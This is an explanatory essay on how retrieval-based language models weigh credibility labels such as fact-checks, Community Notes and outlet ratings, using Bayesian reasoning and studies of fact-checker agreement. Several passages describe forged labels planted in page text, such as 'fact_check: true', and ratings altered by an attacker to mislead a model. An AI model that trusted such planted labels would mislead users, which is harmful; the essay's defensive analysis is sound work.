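# How language models should weigh third-party credibility labels in retrieved content

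## What credibility labels are and how a language model comes to read them

A credibility label is a judgement of how trustworthy a claim, page or outlet is, made by someone other than its author. It may be attached to the content or published elsewhere. Examples include a fact-checker's "false" rating, a note that other users add beneath a misleading post, and a low reliability score for a news site. The person, organisation or system that makes the judgement is the label's issuer. People have seen such labels in search results and on social media for about ten years. AI assistants now encounter them too, because assistants that search the web read pages that carry labels and pages that have been labelled elsewhere.

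One disputed claim can receive several credibility labels. An accusation of voter fraud in the New York City mayoral election began as satire and then spread on Instagram as fact. The news agency AFP published a fact-check headed "False NYC voter fraud accusations originated with satire", but *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists a video with the accusation among the Instagram posts that still had no correcting note. Suppose a blogger also repeated the story as fact, and an assistant retrieves the blog page when a user asks whether the fraud took place. AFP's verdict applies to the blogger's claim. If the blogger copied in a post from the social network X, the original may have a Community Note, a short piece of context written by users. A rating company may have scored the blog as unreliable. The original satire may have had a satire tag on its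 own page, which the blogger left out. The blog page may also reach the assistant with no label.

### What labels judge and who issues them

AFP's "false" is a verdict label, which applies to one claim as the fact-checker worded it. The blogger's wording may differ. A Community Note applies to one post. An outlet rating covers a whole website or publisher, so it is only indirect evidence about the voter-fraud story, and a site with a poor rating can still report an election result correctly. A satire tag marks a text as a joke, so it describes the author's intent. Unlike the other labels, it often comes from the publisher.

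Verdict labels come mainly from professional fact-checkers, and the number of fact-checking projects is falling. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years.

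Many fact-checkers depended on money from social platforms, and the largest policy change came from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026), a note appears on a post when contributors who typically disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. By September 2026 Meta was reporting 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor.

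The notes also differ in kind from the verdicts they replaced. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes from the month before the 2026 midterm elections and used a small language model, Claude Haiku, to sort them by topic. About a quarter concerned US politics. Many of the notes were not fact-checks, because their writers had added unnecessary context or opinions. An assistant that finds a Community Note therefore has to work out from the text what the contributors objected to, if anything, and cannot assume from the note's presence that the content is false.

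The notes and the fact-checks also cover different posts. Meta says it labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old US programme. But in the September analysis, Mantzarlis found a corrective note on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of the X posts.

Outside the United States, Meta's professional fact-checking programme continues for now. On 9 September 2026 the company announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, as a step towards replacing the fact-checkers there. Meta gave no timeline, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that the notes often rely on fact-checking. Loupia's *Meta teste les Community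 Notes en Amérique latine* (2026) reports that during the test the public cannot see the notes and the fact-checkers continue to work.

### How a retrieved page reaches the model

A language model can answer a question from what it learned in training. For recent or obscure matters, developers usually add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software runs a search when a user asks a question, extracts content from the pages it finds, and places that content in the model's input. The model then uses it to answer. A credibility label can be lost at almost any of these steps.

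The model starts by writing a search query, here perhaps "NYC mayoral election voter fraud". A search engine returns a list of results, often with snippets, the line or two of text that it picks from each page. A snippet can omit a page's verdict or even reverse it. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for search with its Claude models, each result contains the page's address, title, age and encrypted content, which the system decrypts for the model. The documentation lists no credibility field. If a rating company has scored the blog, the results will include that score only if it appears in the page's content.

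Next comes page extraction. A web page is a file of HTML, code in which the readable text sits among tags for layout, links and menus. The tool in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* strips this down and hands the model plain text, along with the address, the title and the time of retrieval. Several details of that step matter for labels:

- The tool does not support pages that a browser has to assemble by running JavaScript, so a warning that a script draws on the screen may be missing.
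- It sometimes returns a stored copy, which can be older than the label.
- If the developer has set a length limit, it cuts off whatever lies beyond the limit, including a correction at the foot of a long article.
- In newer versions the model can write code that filters the page before any of it enters the input. A label that the code treats as clutter goes out with the menus.

Developers could avoid some of this loss by giving the model the HTML itself. *HtmlRAG* (2024) recommends this because converting HTML to plain text destroys information. *PIXELRAG* (2026) tested a pipeline that indexed and read raw HTML. That pipeline found the relevant passages about as well as a plain-text pipeline did, but its answers were worse on nearly every benchmark because the tags overwhelmed the model. Developers therefore still extract plain text, and a red banner above a headline may become a stray word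 in the middle of a paragraph or disappear.

The extracted text then joins the user's question and the developer's instructions in the model's input. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The model then writes its answer, usually with citations. In Anthropic's search tool, a citation contains an address, a title and up to 150 characters of the source. A reader who sees only the citation will rarely learn that a label existed, so the model has to mention the label if it matters.

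### Three ways in for a label

A label can enter the input in the page text, as machine-readable markup, or as metadata that the assistant's own pipeline adds.

The simplest way for a label to reach a model is through the page text, which the page's writer controls. AFP's article has the word "False" in its headline, and any extractor will keep it. A blogger may quote a fact-check, or a publisher may print "satire" under the title.

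Markup is structured data for machines, placed in a page's code and not displayed by browsers. Fact-checkers have their own kind, ClaimReview, which dates from 2015. They add it to an article so that search engines, apps and platforms can find the fact-check and show its conclusion elsewhere. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* explains the format with an invented fact-check of the claim that the world is flat.

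| Part of the fact-check | Field in ClaimReview | Value in Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | `claimReviewed` | "The world is flat" |
| Claimant | `author`, inside `itemReviewed` | Square World Society |
| Rating | `reviewRating` | 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the text "False" |
| Reviewer | `author`, at the top level | Example.com science watch |

The field `author` occurs twice, once for the claimant and once for the reviewer, and only its position shows which is which. The number 1 means "false" only to someone who has the scale and knows which end is bad. Software that parses the structure will interpret both correctly, but a model that receives the same block as plain text has to infer the structure.

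For years, ClaimReview markup was used mainly by Google Search, which showed the claim and the fact-checker's conclusion beneath a result. To qualify, the markup had to match the text of the page, and the site needed a corrections policy or a way for users to report errors. Political campaigns and parties could not take part. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) reports that in 2019 Google put the number of impressions at roughly 4 billion a year.

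On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out the display, along with six other types such as vehicle listings. It said that sites did not commonly use these types in Search and that the displays no longer gave users much additional value. It also said the change would not affect page rankings or uses of the markup outside Search. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, reported for Poynter (2025) that a Google spokesperson later called the change a "minor cleanup" with no effect on traffic to the pages. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that had taken funding from Google for its technical tools, complained that the generic results now left out the conclusion.

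The ClaimReview markup is still in place on more than 250,000 fact-checks, by Poynter's count. Schema.org, which maintains the format, gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 domains for the *claimReviewed* field in August 2026. People disagree about whether AI assistants need the markup. In an article for the news site Indicator, excerpted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, someone who had worked on the feature at Google wrote that search with language models had in some ways made the feature's end inevitable, because Google no longer needed claims and ratings sorted into fields. That argument assumes that a model can identify the claim, the claimant and the verdict from a fact-check's text alone. Bill Adair of Duke University, one of ClaimReview's early promoters, wants fact-checkers to keep tagging, partly because he hopes the tags will inform AI search.

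Tests of whether the markup reaches assistants have given conflicting results. searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* ran eight tests on five AI systems and found that they ignored JSON-LD, the format sites usually use for such markup, when they fetched a page directly. In *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, Mark Williams-Cook, a search-marketing specialist, describes getting the opposite result. He invented a company, put its address only inside invalid JSON-LD with made-up fields, and asked several models where the company was based, and they gave him the address. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026) names two of the systems and concludes that they read the markup as ordinary text. That seems right, since a proper parser would probably have ignored the made-up fields.

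Both findings can be true if the result depends on how the page reaches the model. A tool that fetches a page and keeps only its visible text will discard the markup, while a search index may have stored it earlier. Even when the markup reaches the model, it may help little as flat text. *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that adding JSON-LD as flat text made its answers only marginally more accurate (effect size 0.18). The experiment concerned facts about entities in general, so it is only indirect evidence about fact-check ratings.

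Metadata from the pipeline comes from outside the page. Before the model reads the blog post, the developer's software can look up the site in a database of outlet ratings, or send the claim to the search service in Google's *Fact Check Tools API*, which returns published fact-checks. It can then put the result next to the page. A cruder version already exists in Anthropic's search tool, which lets a developer block whole domains. The developer's judgement of an outlet then takes effect before the model has read anything, so the model has no label to weigh.

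### Why the model sees only text

The word "False" in AFP's headline, a leftover `"alternateName": "False"` from the markup and a line such as `fact_check: false` from the pipeline all reach the model as short strings in one long sequence of tokens. The characters don't show who put them there. The blogger could type `fact_check: true` at the top of the post, and if the pipeline writes its own labels in the same style and place, the model has no sure way to tell the two apart.

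The developer can keep the pipeline's labels separate from the page's text by putting them in a field that page authors cannot write to, and by instructing or training the model to treat that field differently from the page. Anthropic's fetch tool already returns the address and retrieval time outside the body of the page, and it could return labels the same way. Separation establishes where a label came from, but not whether the issuer was right or whether the label concerns the claim the user asked about.

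The model has to judge those matters. Its training may have taught it a lot about AFP but nothing about an election that took place later. The model's "belief" in the accusation means the probability it gives to the accusation being true, and its deference to a label is how much the label changes that belief or the answer. Belief and answer can differ, since a model may be nearly certain that the fraud never happened and still need to tell the user that AFP checked the story and traced it to a joke. The question in each case is what the model should believe and what it should tell the user, given the page, the label and what it already knows.

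## How far a label should move a model's belief

Bayes' theorem determines how far a label should move a model's belief, given how often the label appears on false claims and how often it appears on true ones. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a claim is false are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true, so a 50% probability of being false means odds of 1, and an 80% probability means odds of 4.

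### The rule

Let F stand for "the claim is false", T for "the claim is true" and L for "the claim carries a 'false' label". Bayes' theorem puts the probability of F given the label, P(F | L), at P(L | F) × P(F) / P(L). For T the result is P(L | T) × P(T) / P(L). Dividing one by the other cancels P(L):

P(F | L) / P(T | L) = [P(F) / P(T)] × [P(L | F) / P(L | T)]

In words, the odds after the label equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

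Suppose an issuer puts a "false" label on 90% of the false claims it checks and on 2% of the true ones. The label's likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. If a model starts at even odds that a claim is false, the label moves it to odds of 45 to 1, which is a belief of 45/46, or about 97.8%. The numbers here and in every later "suppose" are invented to show the arithmetic.

The same label should have a very different effect on a model that already knows something about the claim. If the model gave the claim a 10% chance of being false, the label should raise that to 83%. If it gave only a 1% chance, the label should raise that to 31%, and the model should still think the claim is probably true. So the right amount of deference isn't a fixed number of percentage points.

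The likelihood ratio depends on whether the issuer can find out the truth and whether it is willing to report it. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, built both factors, expertise and trustworthiness, into a Bayesian model. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing an expert made a claim broadly fitted the model's predictions. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2019), in *Reasoning about dissent*, calculate how likely a report is under each of the four combinations (expert or not, trustworthy or not) and average the results, weighted by the probability of each combination. They do this once assuming the claim is true and once assuming it is false. If an issuer has no expertise, its labels are noise, so the ratio is 1 and they should not change the model's belief. An issuer that sets out to mislead can have a ratio below 1, in which case its "false"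 label should make the claim more believable.

Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that treating expert judgements as evidence is unjustified, because experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. In terms of the rule, this means the ratio is close to 1, which measurements can confirm or refute. Biased fact-checkers would still be useful if they put "false" on false claims much more often than on true ones.

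### When a label is hard to believe

A model often won't know how reliable a label's issuer is. The label should then change the model's beliefs about both the claim and the issuer. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version of this update by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin.

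Suppose the model is 80% sure that an issuer is reliable, and a "false" label from this issuer has a likelihood ratio of 9. On an open question, the label should raise the model's belief that the claim is false from 50% to 90%. If the issuer instead labels as "false" a claim that the model is 99% sure is true, the model's belief that the claim is false should rise from 1% to only about 8%, and its belief that the issuer is reliable should fall from 80% to about 7%. The issuer's next "false" label on an open question should then move the model from 50% to about 54%.

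Collins and colleagues gave participants expected claims, such as that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and unexpected ones, such as that Valium is. They attributed the claims to a nurse or to a drug addict. Participants' trust in the speaker shifted with how expected the claim was. If a model copies this behaviour and is confidently wrong, it will dismiss the label that would have corrected it and trust a good issuer less afterwards. This is most likely with events after the model's training, where it should already be less confident in its beliefs.

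### What forgery does to the ratio

So far the issuer has made honest mistakes. Suppose instead that a forger controls the label on a share q of all claims, marks the true ones "false" and leaves the false ones unmarked. The honest issuer handles the rest. A false claim now carries the label with probability 0.9(1 − q). A true claim can get it through an honest mistake, with probability 0.02(1 − q), or from the forger, with probability q. The likelihood ratio becomes

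0.9(1 − q) / (0.02(1 − q) + q)

| Share of labels the forger controls (q) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the claim is false, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 97.8% |
| 0.02 | 22 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 0.47 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 37% |

A "false" label should not change the model's belief when the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, which happens at q = 0.88/1.88, or about 0.47. Above that value, the label should lower the model's belief that the claim is false.

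Even a small share of forged labels does most of the damage. A forger who controls just 2% of labels halves the ratio, because the label is strong evidence only if it rarely appears on true claims. Better fact-checking can't repair this. Even if the issuer never makes a mistake, the ratio is (1 − q)/q, where q is the forger's share of labels, so it is only 9 when q is 0.1. An issuer that already errs on only 2% of true claims therefore has little to gain from more accuracy until someone stops the forger.

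The effect of forgery also depends on how the forger assigns labels. If he puts "false" on every claim he controls, true or not, he weakens the label but cannot push its ratio below 1. Only a forger who inverts labels can turn a "false" label into evidence that a claim is true.

The value of q depends on the channel through which the label arrives, so the words "AFP: False" should carry more weight in a protected metadata field than in a blog post. It also varies by subject, because forgers are likely to concentrate on subjects such as a disputed election. A model that is unsure of q can use its average estimate in the formula, because the numerator and denominator are both linear in q.

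### Selection, copying and mismatched claims

Even a genuine label needs some corrections before the rule gives sensible answers.

Fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful, so the share of their "false" ratings that are correct is a poor guide to how strong the ratings are as evidence. Suppose 80% of the claims an issuer checks are false, and its "false" ratings have a likelihood ratio of 45. More than 99% of those ratings will be right. If the same issuer, with the same error rates, checked claims of which only 5% were false, about 70% of its "false" ratings would be right.

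The decision to check a claim is evidence too. If false claims are ten times as likely as true ones to be checked, then a "false" label on a claim drawn at random from the web has a ratio of 450. But a model that has read the claim and judged it suspicious has probably noticed the same warning signs as the fact-checker, and would count them twice if it used 450.

Selection can also mislead a model in training. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on 311 claims, each with evidence from sources that had trust ratings. The correct verdict was "refutes" for 67.8% of all claims and for every claim with a low-trust source. Estimated from those examples, the likelihood ratio of a low rating in favor of "refutes" would be infinite. Su and colleagues list this correlation as a limitation.

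A label copied from another label adds no evidence, and even occasional copying makes a second label much weaker. Two independent "false" labels, each with a likelihood ratio of 45, have a combined ratio of 2,025, which would take a belief of 50% to 99.95%. Suppose instead that the second issuer copies the first half the time and checks independently otherwise. Given that the first label is "false", the second will also be "false" 95% of the time if the claim is false and 51% of the time if it is true. The second label's ratio is therefore 0.95/0.51, or about 1.9, instead of 45. Ten blogs that quote AFP's verdict count as one label, and a Community Note and the fact-check it links to are closer to one label than to two.

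Issuers can also be dependent without copying each other, if they share training or methods. Madsen and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which people heard several experts agree on a prediction. When people then learned that the experts had all attended the same school, they believed the prediction less, and the drop was larger if the school was a bad one.

The last correction is for labels that judge a different version of the claim. For example, it is true that accusations of voter fraud in New York spread on Instagram, but a careless pipeline could attach AFP's "false" label to a page that says so. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a label belongs to another claim, whose truth has no bearing on this one and which would be labeled "false" half the time. The ratio then drops from 45 to about 7, roughly as much as it would if a forger controlled a tenth of all labels. It is therefore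 useful for the model to compare the page's wording with that of the claim the fact-checker judged.

Outlet ratings never judge the claim itself. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) give the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible about drugs than about films. They note that nobody has large-scale reliability data broken down by source and type of claim.

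### What a label may change

Researchers disagree about which of a model's outputs a label should affect. On one view, it can affect the answer itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues propose that a model should revise its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, revise it more when a claim would bring it closer to the truth, and keep an answer that was already correct. They surveyed 299 American users of language models, matched to the population by age and sex, and a majority endorsed each principle.

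That is evidence about what users want, but it doesn't show that the principles are right. A model also can't follow the principle about correct answers as an instruction, because it can't reliably identify which of its answers are correct. It can come closest by applying Bayes' rule with well-calibrated beliefs, so that only strong evidence overturns a well-supported answer.

Su and colleagues defend a stricter rule, which they call a contract. Their models receive a claim and several passages of evidence, with a trust rating for the source of each passage. A model then gives a verdict ("supports", "refutes" or "not enough information"), a confidence, and a decision on whether to search for more evidence. Under the contract, the content of the passages decides the verdict, and the ratings may change only the confidence and the search decision. (In their tests the ratings changed some verdicts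 anyway.)

They argue that the ratings should stay out of the verdict because the pipeline assigns them, so they can be wrong or out of date, and an attacker might alter them. In their view this loses nothing, since a model that doubts a source can already express that through its confidence and its search decision. They also accept that a weaker contract is defensible, in which a model could abstain when it has only low-trust sources but a label still could not turn "supports" into "refutes".

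Suppose two web pages on sites with poor outlet ratings both claim that a city's bus fares have risen faster than prices since 2020. One page lists the fares and the official price index for each year, links to both tables and calculates the two increases. The other only makes the claim.

The strict contract works well on the page with the figures, because the model can redo the sums and the site's reputation has no bearing on whether they are right. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains the general idea. In its example, a listener gives a 90% probability to a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist and 10% to an equally surprising one from a juvenile delinquent, because he has only the speakers to go on. Once a speaker lays out a full argument, the speaker's standing should affect the listener's belief much less. The rule accounts for this by using the label's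 likelihood ratio given the argument, which approaches 1 as the model checks more of the steps.

The fares on the bus page are still unchecked, and the site may have copied them wrongly or made them up. Its poor rating is a good reason for the model to lower its confidence somewhat and open the linked tables, and the strict contract allows both. The weaker contract would let the model abstain even when it has been given a good argument. If the label may influence the answer, the outcome depends on whether the model doubts only the figures or dismisses the whole page.

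The page with the bare assertion is harder for the strict contract to handle. The text supports the claim, so the verdict has to be "supports", with low confidence. But the only evidence for the claim is that the site made it, so the strength of that evidence depends on the site's reliability. Suppose a good site is nine times as likely to make such a statement when it is true as when it is false. Reading it there should raise a belief in the claim from 50% to 90%. For a poor site with a ratio of 1.2, the belief should reach only about 55%, and a model that abstains, as the weaker contract permits, represents the evidence more accurately. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) derives the general prediction from the Bayesian approach that content and source reliability interact, so neither has a fixed weight.

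One example in Su and colleagues' paper is close to a bare assertion. The claim is that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence is two numbers from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872. When the site's ratings dropped from high to low, a Qwen3-4B model that Su and colleagues had fine-tuned switched from "supports" to "not enough information". Under the strict contract, this switch is an error. But the numbers are only as reliable as the agency, so a model that accepted the low rating had a reason to answer "not enough information".

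Much of the disagreement is about what a verdict means. If "supports" describes the passages, source ratings are irrelevant to it, and "supports, 30% confident" is a sensible output. If the verdict is the model's best guess about the world, a label must be able to change and sometimes reverse it. For example, when two sites contradict each other, swapping their ratings should reverse the best guess. Su and colleagues have a stronger case when all the ratings fall together, because weak support for a claim is not evidence against it. The exception would be a rating that meant "this site deliberately publishes falsehoods".

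They treat the choice of contract as a design decision. The weaker contract may suit a system that passes its abstentions to human fact-checkers, but a system that publishes verdicts directly, or whose labels an attacker can alter, needs the stricter one. The forgery calculation partly supports this, because as q approaches the break-even point, the ratio approaches 1 and labels should stop affecting the verdict. Labels should then stop affecting confidence and search too, but under the strict contract a forger can still lower a model's confidence in a true claim or trigger pointless searches.

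The contract also concerns ratings of sources, whereas a published fact-check includes evidence that a model can examine. AFP's article, for example, traces the voter-fraud story to a piece of satire, and that evidence may decide the verdict even under the strict contract. A metadata label of "false" with no explanation rests on the issuer's word alone.

### What to tell the user

An assistant that answers in prose can describe what a page claims, report what the label's issuer concluded and give its own view, instead of combining them into one verdict.

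Psychologists have long distinguished knowing what a source said from accepting it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles attributed to sources that most of them trusted, such as the physicist Oppenheimer, or distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases with the trusted sources and 6.6% with the others. Scores on quizzes of four factual questions were almost the same for the two groups of articles, 3.36 and 3.26, so the students learned the material about equally well from both. An assistant needs to make the same distinction to report a blogger's accusation accurately without believing it.

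The experiment can't show how far opinions ought to have moved. Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much the trusted names had increased opinion change and how much the distrusted ones had reduced it.

Four weeks later the gap had closed, with net changes of about 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students had stopped connecting the content with its source. Later research found this "sleeper effect" less dependable than first thought. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, a 2004 synthesis found that it occurs reliably under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it. Even so, the effect gives an assistant some reason to avoid repeating a false story at length with a warning only at the end, since the user may remember the story and forget the warning. The user is probably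 more likely to keep connecting the story with an explanation that it began as satire than with the word "false".

When a model changes its belief mainly because of a label, its answer should name the issuer. "AFP rated this false" lets users apply their own opinion of AFP. It also keeps them from counting one fact-check twice. If the assistant says only that the story is false, someone who has already read AFP's fact-check may mistake the answer for a second, independent check.

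A model that writes "AFP rated this false" risks misrepresenting AFP, because the label may be forged. In the forgery example, with the model starting at 50%, a "false" label is genuine about 89% of the time when q is 0.1 and about 68% of the time when q is 0.3. A model that always credited the issuer would misattribute the rating in the remaining cases. If the model can't confirm where a label came from, it can tell the user that the page displays a rating under AFP's name and that it couldn't find the original.

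The wording of a label also affects how far it moves a model's belief. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models new information about everyday scenes, introduced either as something they had learned or with the words "Someone said that", and measured how far their probabilities moved. The test covered 15 configurations, including Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-7B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 13 of them, the probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less for the "Someone said that" version. Some discount for hearsay makes sense, but Jhang had no standard for the right amount, and an anonymous "someone" is a much weaker source than a named fact-checker. Still, if a developer's pipeline writes "this claim is false" instead of "AFP rated this claim false", the model may defer to the label more than it should.

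When a model has good grounds to think the issuer is wrong, it should report the rating and explain why it disagrees. For instance, if a fact-checker had rated the bus-fare claim "false", the model could tell the user about the rating, add that the published fares and price index appear to support the claim, and link to both tables.

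## How accurate professional fact-checks and outlet ratings are

To measure how often a fact-checker is wrong, researchers need the right answer from an independent source. For most disputed claims they have no such source, because the fact-check is the most careful investigation anyone has made. Most studies therefore compare fact-checkers with each other and treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

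Agreement between fact-checkers can overstate their accuracy. Two fact-checkers who rely on the same faulty statistics will make the same mistake. They also read each other's work and sometimes cite it when a claim resurfaces, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*. Some agreement is also due to chance, because most of the claims they check are false. Two fact-checkers who rated 80% of claims false at random and the rest true would agree 68% of the time.

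### Snopes and PolitiFact

For *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected 22,349 articles that the American fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software found 749 Snopes claims, about 6% of Snopes's total, that PolitiFact had apparently checked too. The two fact-checkers gave the same rating to 521 of these claims and different ratings to 228, or 30%. Lee and colleagues then reviewed the 228 by hand and identified the cause of each disagreement.

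| Cause of the different ratings | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 | Snopes can rate a claim "miscaptioned" or "scam" |
| Different focus | 59 | Congress gave itself a 21% pay rise: "false" at Snopes, "mostly false" at PolitiFact, because office budgets had gone up |
| Different claims | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot ("true"); only one person died that day ("false") |
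| Different dates | 13 | The rapper DMX was vaccinated days before his heart attack: "unproven" at Snopes, "false" at PolitiFact three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson's view on voter fraud |

Even the contradiction is a dispute about interpretation. Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and stripped of citizenship, and both fact-checkers rated the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes rated it "mostly true" because it thought he meant immigrants, while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because it thought "anyone" could include any American.

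The drop from 228 conflicts to one depends on people reading the articles. A student and the first author checked whether the claims really matched and sorted the reasons for disagreement, and all the authors then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed (appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*). Recoding the labels achieves much less, since 193 of the 749 pairs still disagreed after Lee and colleagues merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false".

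A model that receives only the raw labels will encounter all 228 conflicts. To resolve them as Lee and colleagues did, it would need both rating scales, the exact wording of both claims, the publication dates and often the articles. If a pipeline passes on only "Snopes: Unproven" and "PolitiFact: False" for the DMX story, the model can't determine that PolitiFact published later and cited Snopes's article. With the dates, the model could treat PolitiFact's verdict as an update.

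Some of the pairs whose ratings agreed may also be mismatched. The software paired claims by the words they shared, and Lee and colleagues' appendix *Matching claims* reports that a quarter of its matches were wrong in a test on hand-labelled data. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be mismatches. Lee and colleagues found 57 among the pairs that disagreed, but they don't describe any hand check of the 521 that agreed, which could contain about 130 more. A mismatched pair isn't evidence that fact-checkers agree, even if both claims were rated "false".

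### Agreement on other claims

The hand-labelled data came from Chloe Lim, who had compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Among 1,503 fact-checks, she found only 77 statements that both had checked. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two agreed on 49 of them (64%). Agreement was good on obvious truths and falsehoods and lower in the ambiguous range, according to Lee and colleagues' summary of her results. *FACTors* also cites a study of five Brazilian fact-checkers during the 2022 election, in which the verdicts agreed in 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks.

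The FACTors dataset could support a much larger comparison. It contains 118,112 fact-checked claims in English from 39 organisations, published between 1995 and 2025, including 2,977 that more than one organisation investigated. Altuncu and colleagues left the overlapping verdicts separate so that others could study how they vary. Any such study will have to allow for the fact that some apparent conflicts will be errors in converting the verdicts to a common scale. For about 46,000 of the fact-checks, Altuncu and colleagues assigned the standard rating with a small language model that was right 85% of the time in testing, and they corrected only its least confident predictions by hand.

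*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post rated Donald Trump's statements during his first presidency. Of the 513 statements that PolitiFact rated "half true" or worse, 77.4% also appeared in the Post's database of his false and misleading claims. The two mostly agreed that a statement was wrong but differed on how wrong it was. The Post grades falsehoods by number of Pinocchios, and across 109 statements its grades had a correlation of only 0.45 with PolitiFact's ratings. The correlation would probably have been higher if the comparison had included true statements.

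Markowitz and colleagues also came closer than most researchers to checking the verdicts independently. All four investigated ten of the statements themselves, without consulting any published fact-check. They agreed unanimously on eight and by three to one on the other two, and their results supported the published verdicts. But ten statements are too few to estimate an error rate, and both organisations had already considered all ten worth checking.

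Agreement is much lower on claims that fact-checkers did not choose themselves. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports an experiment in which Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts from X that users had asked an AI assistant to check. The professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, and the assistant Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time. One likely reason for the low agreement is that fact-checkers normally pick claims they can settle, while users ask about anything.

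Experts also disagree about how strict to be. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tested AI news reporting, experts judging whether claims were accurate reached an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most of the disagreement was about the threshold for calling a claim accurate. For example, experts could differ on how many governments have to criticise the UN Security Council before it is accurate to write that "most states" do. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was open to real doubt. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The review shows that careful people miss false details in mostly accurate text, but the 60% is not the experts' error rate because the review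 covered only claims where they and the AI disagreed.

### Why "half true" is weaker evidence than "false"

Markowitz and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between PolitiFact and the Washington Post on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its lowest rating. For statements that PolitiFact rated "half true", the number of Pinocchios the Post gave looked almost random. For example, PolitiFact rated Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land. The Post gave the same claim four Pinocchios, its worst rating.

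A rating in the middle of the scale can mean that a claim has one true part and one false part, is accurate but misleading, or exaggerates something real. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out that fact-checkers have no agreed way to categorise such claims. Researchers also categorise them differently. Markowitz and colleagues counted "half true" as false, while Lee and colleagues counted Snopes's equivalent, "mixture", as neither true nor false.

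Ratings also depend on the habits of individual fact-checkers. *Rating preference across authors*, another appendix to Lee and colleagues' study, reports that some Snopes writers used the middle ratings much more than others did, although the writers may also have covered different subjects. Poynter (2017) warned in an article on rating scales that editors' standards can also drift over the years.

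A middle rating is weak evidence because true and false claims both receive it fairly often. Suppose an issuer gives "half true" to 20% of false claims and 15% of true ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.3, which should raise a model's probability that the claim is false from 50% to only 57%. "Missing context" may be even weaker evidence of falsehood, since the labeled sentence can be literally correct.

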